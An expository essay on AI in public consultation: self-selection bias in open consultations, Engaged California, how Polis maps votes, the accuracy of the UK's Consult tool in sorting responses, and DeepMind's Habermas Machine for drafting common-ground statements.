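Over 18,000 people took part in "What do you think, Finland?", a consultation that the innovation agency Sitra held in 2024 on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). Finland has about 5.6 million inhabitants, so the fraction who took part, f, is about 0.0032, and the square root of (1 − f)/f is about 17.6. The correlation between taking part and holding a given opinion is unknown, so the value used here, 0.005, is an assumption. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size, but negative, between responding to surveys and supporting Donald Trump before the 2016 American election.

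With an evenly split population the error is 0.005 × 17.6 × 0.5, or 0.044. If exactly half of all Finns agreed with a statement, 54.4 per cent of the participants would. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal makes σ cancel out and gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.003225 / 0.000025 ≈ 129

On this assumption, the 18,000 volunteers' answers reflect the country's average opinion about as accurately as those of 129 people picked at random. The table shows how strongly this result depends on ρ, again for a statement that half the country agrees with.

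| Assumed ρ | Supporters taking part, per 10,000 | Opponents taking part, per 10,000 | Agreement among participants | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.7 | 31.6 | 50.9% | 3,225 |
| 0.005 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 54.4% | 129 |
| 0.01 | 37.8 | 26.5 | 58.8% | 32 |
| 0.02 | 43.5 | 20.8 | 67.6% | 8 |

Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means that supporters are about a fifth more likely than opponents to take part, which seems an ordinary difference for a political consultation. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help. If supporters remain a fifth more likely to take part, agreement among participants will be 54.4 per cent whether 18,000 or 180,000 answer. The usual margin of error, which assumes random selection, would shrink as more people answered and make the wrong figure look more reliable.

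Organisers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, such as young men or people in the north. This corrects for the traits they recorded but not for differences within each group, for instance if the young men who answer care more about politics than other young men. The best check is to ask a random sample a few of the same questions and compare the answers.

An open invitation like the Finnish consultation's is still a good way to collect ideas and complaints, because a useful idea is useful however unusual its author is. The formula gives reason for caution about the percentages, and each statement has its own ρ, so the participants could match the country closely on schools but be far off on immigration.

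### Open invitations, lotteries and combinations of the two

An open invitation costs little, but an organised campaign can fill the room with its supporters, which is the weakness of the open forum in Fishkin's trilemma. Random selection from a list of addresses prevents this because nobody can volunteer, but it doesn't remove self-selection, since people can decline. Suppose a city writes to 10,000 random households, 500 people accept, and the city draws 100 of them to match the census by age, sex and education. The 100 will match the city on those three traits, but all of them will be people who accept such invitations.

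Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes an online discussion among a representative sample of more than 700 Californians about the future of their state. The organisers also had two control groups that did not deliberate, one of which received the video briefing. If opinions change only among those who deliberated, the discussion probably changed them, but if they change as much among people who only watched the video, the discussion added little. Without a comparison group, organisers can't distinguish between these two cases.

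Some designs alternate between a large open group and a small selected one. Waves, a €1 million trial by the British think tank Demos and several partners, first took this approach in the London borough of Camden. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, over 1,200 residents first answered one question about adult social care: what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed support? The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online discussions of the subject. In the third phase, the wider public gives its views on the smaller group's ideas, and in the fourth, the smaller group considers the response and reaches its conclusions. A second trial is to follow in South Staffordshire.

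Alternating between the two methods has an advantage over using either alone. The 1,200 can raise matters that 41 people wouldn't think of, and the 41 have time to weigh them. But the lottery drew only on residents who had already chosen to answer a question about social care. Balancing the 41 by age and ethnicity can't include a night-shift carer who never saw the question. A lottery among all addresses, followed by an open call for ideas, would avoid this problem, but fewer people would respond.

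A group of 41 is also too small to work as a poll. Even a perfect random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a minority that makes up 2 per cent of the borough has only a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one seat, compared with 95 per cent in an assembly of 150. If the wider public rejects a proposal from the 41, that is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both groups consist of volunteers.

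People who are chosen to take part may still not speak. Demos tried part of the conversation with trained facilitators and part without, with the software prompting people who had not spoken. In the sessions without facilitators, between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas. But there were silences, and one participant reported that two others hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Demos considers it an open question whether software can replace facilitators. The answer affects how far deliberation can expand, because software can run a thousand small groups at once but few councils could pay for a thousand facilitators.

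### Engaged California

California has gone further than most governments in building such a process into its administration. Its Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, which has held three rounds since February 2025, each with a different group of people.

Engaged California's first consultation concerned recovery from the wildfires that struck Los Angeles in January 2025. Nearly 8,000 people had signed up by July, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), but far fewer contributed. Jeffery Marino, who directs the state office that runs the programme, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design it, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that more than 900 people had left more than 1,300 comments. Participants opted in and rated the importance of ten topics. Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* reports that staff used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language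 model, to look for themes in the comments. They gave most attention to answers that kept appearing when they reworded their prompts.

A group of policy experts, disaster-relief specialists and community leaders then used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options. Residents discussed these on an anonymous, moderated platform and cast 3,977 votes. That is about 209 votes per option, so most of the 900 people did not vote on a typical one. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* gives the five options with the most support, which became the action plan:

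- bury power lines and prevent equipment from starting fires (92 per cent average support)
- improve the water supply for firefighting (87 per cent)
- strengthen emergency communications (86 per cent)
- help people find financial support (82 per cent)
- dedicate teams to building permits (82 per cent)

Choosing the options with the widest agreement left the hardest disputes unresolved. In the first phase, residents disagreed about gas heating, denser housing and whether anyone should rebuild in the most dangerous areas, and none of the five priorities settles these questions. They also disagreed about whether the electricity company or its customers should pay to bury the lines. The option that won 92 per cent support leaves out who pays, which must have made it easier to support.

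Marino and Weinberg write that survivors made trade-offs. Weinberg was more cautious in his earlier assessment, *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (2025). He defends the short, text-based format as suitable for people who had just lost their homes, but thinks such formats are generally insufficient for resolving complex trade-offs. He judges that the pilot reached diverse residents reasonably well given the time available, and calls for an independent evaluation and for stratified sampling, which fills a quota from each part of the population.

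It is hard to tell what the vote changed. The state lists government actions beside each priority, including faster permits, a review of emergency alerts and plans to put more cables underground. But the governor signed his order to speed up the work on power lines in March 2025, the same month residents began to comment and well before anyone voted. Other actions came later, and the plan may have contributed to them. To show that it did, the state would have to identify decisions that officials would have made differently without the plan.

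The second round, in July 2025, was for the state's own employees, who number more than 247,000. Over 1,450 took part, about 6 in every 1,000. *Engaged California Deliberative Democracy Survey Results*, from ACSS, an association of state supervisors and managers, counts 2,627 ideas under ten themes, with recruitment, hiring and retention at the top. It reports that the Office of Data and Innovation has acted on many of them. ACSS also plans to meet the state's personnel department to protect its members' interests as the changes go ahead. The employees who took part could offer good ideas about hiring, but unlike the association, they had no authority to bargain for their colleagues.

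The third round, on AI and the economy, was the first open to the whole state. Its questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Marino and Weinberg had announced that a random and representative set of people would then deliberate by video. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* specifies that a lottery would choose them from people who had answered the questionnaire and said they were interested, so selection was random only among volunteers, as in Camden.

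Who chooses to take part could matter a good deal on this subject. Marino and Weinberg report that half of San Francisco Bay Area residents say AI has already reshaped their careers, while majorities elsewhere in the state say it hasn't touched their jobs. A person whose career has changed has more reason to answer a questionnaire about AI, and probably has different views on regulation. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* describes a dashboard that shows staff which regions and industries are missing, so that they can direct their outreach there.

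Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part in the surveys and live discussions. The governor announced the results on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None of the three is about jobs, although the questionnaire was about work. Participants may have cared more about the other issues, or these categories may include what they wrote about employment.

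A survey of 1,601 adult Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives some outside support for the general direction. It found majorities in favour of putting safety before innovation, and support for making companies test their most advanced systems. Carnegie is a partner in Engaged California, so the survey is not fully independent, but it did not depend on who had signed up for the programme.

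The state gave this round a clearer route into policy than the earlier ones. An executive order of 21 May tells departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which requires them to act but lets them judge how much to do. In September, before the report appeared, the governor signed dozens of AI bills, some to protect workers and people who live near data centres. In November he released proposals for independent audits and a power to shut down dangerous AI systems. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* attributes the proposals to a panel of four experts he convened after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies. The proposals fit what the 2,700 participants asked for, but the attacks might have led a government to propose the same things without consulting them.

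Much of the praise for Engaged California comes from people who worked on it. Marino runs it, and Weinberg helped design it. *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool*, in Zócalo Public Square, calls the pilot a pleasant surprise, and its writer advised the state as it built the platform. Marino and Weinberg say that outside scholars evaluate every round, but they don't name the scholars or report their findings. The office does release its raw data, code and methods, so a critic could repeat the analysis. It is harder to find out how the participants differed from everyone else, because that takes data on people who never signed up.

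### Language, access and distrust of AI

Some people stay away because taking part is too difficult or expensive. Weinberg recommends stipends, childcare, materials in several languages and help for people who are not used to computers. The wildfire pilot could not pay participants directly because of limits on public agencies, so he suggests that outside partners pay them. Payment matters for accuracy as well as fairness. If only people with free evenings take part, and their opinions on rent or working hours differ from those of people with two jobs, the correlation in Meng's formula rises.

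AI can lower some of these barriers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's report, based on a joint paper with the OECD, examined 50 cases from 22 countries and found that automated translation was among the most common uses. It also warns of new forms of digital exclusion. Translation lets people join a discussion in Spanish or Tagalog, but someone who reads no English can't check whether the English version of her comment matches what she meant. A city could ask bilingual residents to check a random sample of the translations, starting with the languages that the fewest of its staff speak.

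Other people could easily take part but don't want AI involved. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany to read about deliberation in which either AI or humans carried out tasks such as moderating. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected lower-quality discussion. The effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky and weaker among those who expected it to benefit society.

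The experiment measured what people said they would do after reading a description, and some of them might join anyway if the subject were their own street. But random assignment makes it likely that the mention of AI caused the difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education or age. The usual quotas would miss this divide, because a panel can have the right number of pensioners and graduates and still contain too few people who distrust AI.

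The absence of AI sceptics is most serious when the consultation is also about AI. Suppose half of a state's residents want strict limits on AI, but they are a fifth less likely than the others to join a consultation that uses it. Only 44 per cent of participants will then want strict limits, and the government will conclude that most people don't. California's AI round was exposed to this problem because the state asked about AI and also used it to analyse the answers. The themes it found favour regulation, so if sceptics did stay away, support for regulation across the state may be stronger than the report suggests.

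People can't consent to a process that is hidden from them, so organisers shouldn't say less about the software, even if that could raise participation. A better way to raise it is to offer a route run by people, such as a meeting with a human facilitator or a paper form that an official reads, and to publish each route's results separately. Giving an AI delegate to everyone who stays away would be a poor substitute, since some of them stay away because they don't want a machine involved.

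### A public of eight billion

Companies release AI systems in many countries at once, so some organisations have tried to consult people worldwide. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked with Anthropic on the principles that Americans proposed for an AI system, runs recurring consultations called Global Dialogues. In a typical round, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online, write replies in their own words and vote on each other's replies. The organisers recruit participants mostly through online survey panels and aim for a balance of ages, sexes and regions.

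There is a good case for trying. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that people want action on AI but trust neither governments nor technology companies to take it. He proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts handle the technical work, and cites the same organisation's earlier Alignment Assemblies as one model. Without such efforts, a few companies would mostly have to guess what people in Kenya or Indonesia want from their products.

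It is unclear who counts as the public in a global assembly. If a thousand seats are divided by population, each seat represents about 8.2 million people, so India gets around 178 seats and Finland, with 5.6 million people, gets less than one. If every country gets the same number of seats, one Finn has as much representation as 260 Indians. National democracies face this problem too, but their constitutions usually settle it. The organisers of a global assembly must choose a rule themselves, and a different rule could produce a different majority from the same opinions.

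Online panels also exclude people without internet access. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were offline, which is about 270 of every thousand people in the world. A panel can fill its quota for rural women in a poor country with women who have a smartphone, time for surveys and one of the languages on offer, but their experience of AI may have little in common with their neighbours'. This limitation is tolerable for a company that wants to know what its users think, but serious for a claim about humanity as a whole.

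The people in the sample also have no authority from the people they resemble. No world government receives the results, so their effect depends on whether companies and national regulators choose to use them. In Ovadya and colleagues' terms, the dialogues only inform decisions.

AI affects people who never use it. Someone whose well runs low after a data centre opens nearby may have no account with any AI company and no place on a survey panel. A company might reasonably define its public as its users, since they can report what the product does to them, but that definition would leave this person out. Organisers could reach people like her only by going to areas with data centres and sampling residents separately.

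## How thousands of comments become a picture of opinion

After a consultation, somebody has to condense people's answers into something a council can read in an evening. Software can do this using either people's votes or the text of their comments. Polis, the platform behind the Finnish consultation, draws its opinion map from the votes alone. Language models work from the text, and their results are much harder to check.

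### From votes to a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in detail in *Polis*. They work for the organisations that develop the software, so they know it well and have an interest in its success. An organiser posts an open question, often with a few starter statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and can add their own. They can't reply to each other, which makes it hard to drag the discussion off topic.

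The software records the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement is +1, a disagreement is −1 and a pass is 0. Four residents of the town with the disputed shopping street might produce this one:

| Resident | Vans only before 10 a.m. | Close the street at weekends | More bicycle racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | not seen |
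| Chloe | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dev | not seen | −1 | +1 |

Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement, so Ben gets 0.67 for the bicycle racks and Dev gets 0.33 for the vans. These guesses pull people who cast few votes towards the centre of the map. Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and corrects for this pull by multiplying everyone else's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they otherwise would.

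With 100 statements, each participant has 100 coordinates, too many to draw. Polis reduces them to two using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of votes that varies most between participants, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The two sums give each participant's position on the map, so people who vote alike tend to land near each other.

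The software then divides the participants into groups by K-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. Because it never tries one group, the map will show at least two even for a town with no real divisions.

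### A score that rewards agreement across groups

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* gives two aims for Polis: to show participants where they stand in relation to others, and to bring out points of rough consensus. For the second aim, Polis scores every statement by a product over the groups:

score = Πᵢ (aᵢ + 1) / (nᵢ + 2)

aᵢ is the number of people in group i who agree with the statement, and nᵢ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with few votes from looking unanimous. If a group's only vote is in favour, its fraction is 2/3 rather than 1.

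Suppose that everyone in a group of 80 and a group of 20 votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 4 | 74% | 71/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| B | 52 | 13 | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

Statement A has nine more supporters than statement B, but B scores about twice as high. A has 18 more supporters than B in the larger group, which makes its fraction there 1.34 times B's. It has nine fewer in the smaller group, which makes its fraction there 0.36 times B's. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, strong support in one group can't make up for weak support in the other.

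The formula counts groups equally, whatever their size, which is a value judgement. One more agreement in the group of 20 raises B's score by about 7 per cent, while one more in the group of 80 raises it by about 2 per cent. Anyone who thinks each person should count equally has reason to object, since 74 of the 100 people agreed with A. The argument for the formula is that a large group could otherwise present its own opinion as everybody's. Small and colleagues say the formula helps protect against tyranny of the majority.

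That protection is limited. If all 20 people in the smaller group want a ramp at every shop and only 10 of the other 80 agree, the statement scores 0.13, below both A and B. Each group, including the larger one, has close to a veto, so a need that only a minority feels ranks low. The protection also applies only to a minority that the analysis identifies as a group. If 20 wheelchair users are scattered among 1,000 participants and disagree with one another about everything except ramps, they don't form a group, so the score includes no separate fraction for them.

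### What Polis found about Uber

In 2015, Taiwan's vTaiwan process used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements. After the software dropped participants who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

The map showed one group for Uber and one against, but both agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance and that the government should regulate the business fairly. They disagreed about whether taxi drivers have bad manners, but few people disputed that taxi services could improve. A poll with fixed questions could easily have missed these points of agreement, which are the paper's best evidence for letting participants write the statements. Small and colleagues also credit Polis with helping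 to produce national legislation, but they do not trace how the agreement changed the law.

The map left out about 72 per cent of the variation in the votes, as its horizontal axis captured 22 per cent and its vertical axis 6.2 per cent. Some of the missing variation was surely noise, but some may have been disagreement that cut across the two camps. Statements with broad support can also be too vague to settle anything. One of the most popular in Taiwan began by calling safety the top priority, which few people would vote against.

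Timing affects the result too. People who vote early miss later statements unless they come back. Newer versions of Polis choose which statements to show with a formula that favours those that are new, widely agreed with, or useful for placing participants on the map. The boost for new statements fades as votes come in, and a statement with little support is then shown less, perhaps before it has reached the people it matters to.

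### From text to themes

Summarising written comments with a language model typically takes three steps. The model reads the comments and proposes a list of themes, such as deliveries, disabled parking and noise. It then assigns each comment to one or more themes. Finally, a person or a model writes a summary from the number of comments on each theme and some example comments.

Mistakes at each step have different effects. If a theme is missing from the list, no comments can be counted under it. If the model puts a comment under the wrong theme, the counts for both that theme and the correct one are wrong. The person writing the summary can turn "31 per cent of comments mention noise" into "residents want less noise", even if some of those comments welcomed the noise. Asking a model for a summary in one step is quicker, but it leaves no list of themes or assignments to check.

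The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult that analyses the responses in separate steps. Consult proposes themes from all the responses, officials revise the list, and a language model then assigns the responses to the themes. Officials can correct the assignments, and they interpret the resulting counts themselves.

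### How accurately Consult sorts comments

In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult, a tool their own team had built, on a live consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Four officials revised the themes, and six reviewers divided up the responses and corrected the themes Consult had assigned to them.

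The test measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the themes Consult assigned that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct themes that Consult assigned. If a reviewer thinks a comment is about cost and safety and Consult assigns only cost, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The F1 score is then 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier evaluation of the tool, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62 per cent of the time. Consult seems to do nearly as well as a second person, though the comparison somewhat overstates its performance because the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and people tend to leave a plausible answer alone. The reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds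 on each response, which is enough to read a short comment but hardly enough to think of a theme that isn't on the list.

Consult also missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. The widest gap was in the use of "Other", the label for reasons that the list didn't cover. Consult used it 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason.

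Some of those additions were slips, and some only marked comments as negative. The reviewers later found that Consult's original long list had already contained most of the missing themes, and concluded that they should have trusted it more and changed it less. The themes seem to have been lost when the list was cut down, which is an old problem in summarising and would exist without AI.

Makinson and colleagues call the effect on the ranking of themes negligible, and on most questions the average theme moved by about one place or less. In their own example from the second question, however, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 mentions and another second with 277. After the corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250. The same three themes stayed at the top, but Consult's original ranking had put the wrong one first.

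A larger test followed when the Independent Water Commission reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. This is good evidence that Consult can match people at this task.

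The announcement also includes a weaker comparison. Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. For example, a third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and with both at once 35 per cent of the time, would agree with at least one of them 75 per cent of the time. So most of the gap between 83 and 55 could come from the way the government counted agreement.

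According to the same announcement, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, more than 96 per cent of them through campaigns. It considered 4,146 of these separately because they didn't follow its questionnaire, and its policy experts read the long submissions from companies and other organisations themselves. The announcement's figure is therefore probably the total number of responses received, including some that Consult didn't sort.

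Twenty-two hours is also too short for anyone to have checked them all, since checking 50,000 responses at the Scottish pace would take about 320 hours. In May 2025 the UK government had said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. This is reasonable if they check a random sample and check rare themes most closely. Otherwise, nobody may read an unusual comment that the model misfiled.

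### Where minority views disappear

A model can score well on average and still miss a minority's view. If 980 of 1,000 comments are about parking and 20 are about wheelchair access, a model that gets every parking comment right and every access comment wrong is 98 per cent accurate.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gathers 4,500 judgements of summaries from the standpoint of individual participants, and finds that summaries by language models tend to under-represent minority positions. The researchers also trained a smaller model to make such judgements, so that many summaries can be tested cheaply. A council would still need people to check this model on a new subject, since it could miss the same things as the model that wrote the summaries.

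Supporters of AI in deliberation acknowledge the problem. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues that found the same bias and showed that summaries change with the order of the comments. For example, a program that can't take in 1,000 comments at once might summarise ten batches of 100 and keep the five biggest themes from each. Twenty comments about wheelchair access would be lost in the first round if they were spread evenly, two to a batch, but would probably survive if they arrived together and made up a fifth of one batch.

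Common measures of summary quality may not catch any of this. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) points to earlier findings that two summaries can be close in overall meaning even though one suppresses a minority view. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) argues that standard measures don't show which speakers a summary of a parliamentary debate includes or omits, or whose positions it reports faithfully. A voter would want to know these things before relying on a one-page account of a debate.

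The evidence supports using language models to sort large numbers of comments into themes that people have reviewed. It is much weaker for short summaries that a model writes by itself, especially where a small group has the most to lose.

### What governments are doing

Governments already use AI in citizen participation, although these problems remain unsolved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a joint study by the OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine uses: information development, sense-making, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation and architecture. The three most widespread are translation, virtual assistants that answer participants' questions, and sense-making, which includes sorting comments as Consult does.

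Most adoption consists of pilots and one-off projects. Local governments lead, though a growing number of national governments are developing common tools or strategies. The benefits the study lists are easier access, larger scale, better communication and lower cost. The risks include digital exclusion, skewed data, invented content and excessive reliance on the software, as well as the opportunities missed when a government does nothing. The study recommends that governments disclose their use of AI, consider open-source systems and keep low-tech ways to take part.

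The study rests on desk research and known cases, so it is a better guide to what governments try than to how often those efforts succeed. A policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung concludes that AI strengthens participation only if it helps governments listen without replacing democratic judgement.

### Five standards for a summary

Beth Simone Noveck, who is developing a course on public engagement for officials, explains why that condition is hard to meet. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), she argues that AI is making it cheap for governments to listen, so the difficulty now is listening well. Every summary includes some things and omits others, and so determines what an institution learns. She asks that AI-assisted listening meet five standards: fidelity, plurality, traceability, contestability and a connection to decisions.

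Human summaries also leave things out, and if nobody reads 50,000 comments, they are no more visible than those a model drops. AI summaries should therefore be compared with what officials would otherwise have done. But the standards are useful for both kinds of summary, and outsiders can check most of them if the organiser publishes the comments with names removed.

Fidelity means that the summary is true to what people said. A reader can check this by drawing 100 comments at random, deciding what each is about, and only then looking at the assigned themes. Deciding first avoids the weakness of the Scottish test. If the themes are wrong for 10 comments, the error rate in the whole collection is probably between 5 and 18 per cent.

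A random sample is a poor way to check plurality, the preservation of different views and disagreements. If 20 of 1,000 comments are about wheelchair access, a sample of 100 will contain only about two of them. It is better to search for a view that few people hold and see whether the summary mentions it. Someone with the software can also delete those 20 comments and rerun it on the rest. If the summary doesn't change, it never represented them. Shuffling the comments shows whether their order affects the summary. Consult's code is open source, so anyone who can get the comments can run these experiments.

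A summary is traceable if readers can follow each claim in it back to the evidence. The water commission's summary lists nationalisation as a theme in 19 per cent of responses to one question. That is about 69 of 361 responses, all from people who had chosen "other" as their top priority, so the figure doesn't show that a fifth of the public wants nationalisation. Readers can work this out because the Commission gave both the percentage and the total. To check how the responses were sorted into themes, they would also need to see which 69 were counted. Polis's map is easy to trace because every percentage on it comes from votes that participants cast themselves.

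A summary is contestable if the people it represents can get its errors corrected. In the Scottish test, government reviewers corrected the themes Consult assigned to comments, but the person who wrote a comment may be the first to notice that a model has misread it. One can check for contestability by submitting a comment, finding out which themes it was assigned and asking for a correction. The summary fails this check if the organiser offers no way to do this before the decision, or never reports how many corrections it made.

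The link between a consultation and the decisions that follow is the hardest to establish. The OECD says the gap between participation and decision-making is one of the main obstacles to meaningful participation. It also found that 69 per cent of people who feel they have a say in government decisions have high trust in government, compared with 22 per cent of those who don't. However, people who already trust the government may be more likely to believe that it listens. A reader can compare the proposals before and after a consultation and look for published reasons for each change and each popular request the government refused.

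Part of this is possible in Scotland, because the government published revised proposals for cosmetic procedures along with its analysis of the responses. The bill that followed became law on 12 May 2026. That sequence doesn't prove that the comments changed anything, since ministers may have planned the revisions anyway. Officials' internal advice would be better evidence, and people can request it under freedom of information law. The Scottish Government's *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Bill queries* (2026) records one such request, for correspondence and briefing notes on how officials had chosen the consultation period.

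## How AI drafts statements that people who disagree can accept

An AI mediator drafts shared statements from participants' own views, to find wording that people on opposing sides will accept. An accurate summary of their dispute would not bring them closer to agreement. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested in 2023. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

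### From five opinions to one text

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, put UK residents into groups of up to five and gave each group a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
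3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule, the Schulze method, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each person writes a private critique of it.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and the participants rank these too.
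8. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The smaller model gives each draft a score for each person. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings, using a standard formula for the chance that somebody prefers draft a to draft b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rₐ − r_b))

Here rₐ and r_b are the scores of the two drafts. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that this simulated election was the main reason people endorsed the statements.

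People vote at three points, so they have a real say over the text, but they can only vote on drafts that won the predicted election. If the model misjudges what somebody wants, she may never see the draft she would have liked best. In their later essay on the system, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

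Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind system from 2022, trained further on data from 2,473 people. They did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only written instructions. A council that asked an ordinary chatbot of that time for a compromise would probably have got a worse one than these models could write. Models have improved a great deal since, so somebody would need to repeat the comparison.

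### Counting the rankings

Suppose seven residents rank three statements about the disputed shopping street. "Weekends" would close it to cars every weekend, "Summer" would close it every day from June to August, and "Slow" would keep it open to cars at walking pace.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Weekends | Summer | Slow |
| 2 | Summer | Slow | Weekends |
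| 2 | Slow | Weekends | Summer |

Five of the seven prefer Weekends to Summer, and five prefer Summer to Slow, but four prefer Slow to Weekends. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever statement wins, most of the group would have preferred another.

The Schulze method compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of people on the winning side. Weekends beats Summer with five votes and Summer beats Slow with five, so the chain from Weekends to Slow has a strength of five. The only chain from Slow to Weekends is Slow's direct victory, which has a strength of four. Weekends therefore finishes ahead of Slow, although it loses to Slow head to head.

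| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends and Summer | 5 (direct) | 4 (through Slow) | Weekends |
| Weekends and Slow | 5 (through Summer) | 4 (direct) | Weekends |
| Summer and Slow | 5 (direct) | 4 (through Weekends) | Summer |

Weekends finishes ahead of the other two statements and wins. This example has seven people because, in a group of five, a circle among three statements always leaves a tie at the top.

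The researchers chose the method because near-copies of a statement don't split its vote. This matters because a language model writes 16 drafts, and several may differ by only a few words. If people voted only for their favourite, Weekends would lead with three votes, and the other two statements would have two each. If a near-copy of Weekends then took one of its three votes, Weekends would lose its lead. Under the Schulze method, either Weekends or its near-copy would still win.

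Rankings also limit exaggeration. Someone who detests a statement can only rank it last, whereas averaging scores would give her a reason to overstate her dislike. But rankings don't remove the incentive to lie. If the two residents who favour Summer pretend to like Slow best, Slow beats each of the other statements by four votes to three, and the two get their second choice instead of their last. To do this, they have to guess how the other five will rank the statements, which is hard when everyone writes in private but easier if the same people use the system every month.

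People could also manipulate the machine by submitting insincere opinions and critiques, which is harder to analyse. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine relies on honest input, and they call for tests in which people try to manipulate it. Participants in the 2024 experiments had little reason to try, because no law or budget depended on what they wrote.

### What the participants preferred

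The study had 5,734 participants across several experiments. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

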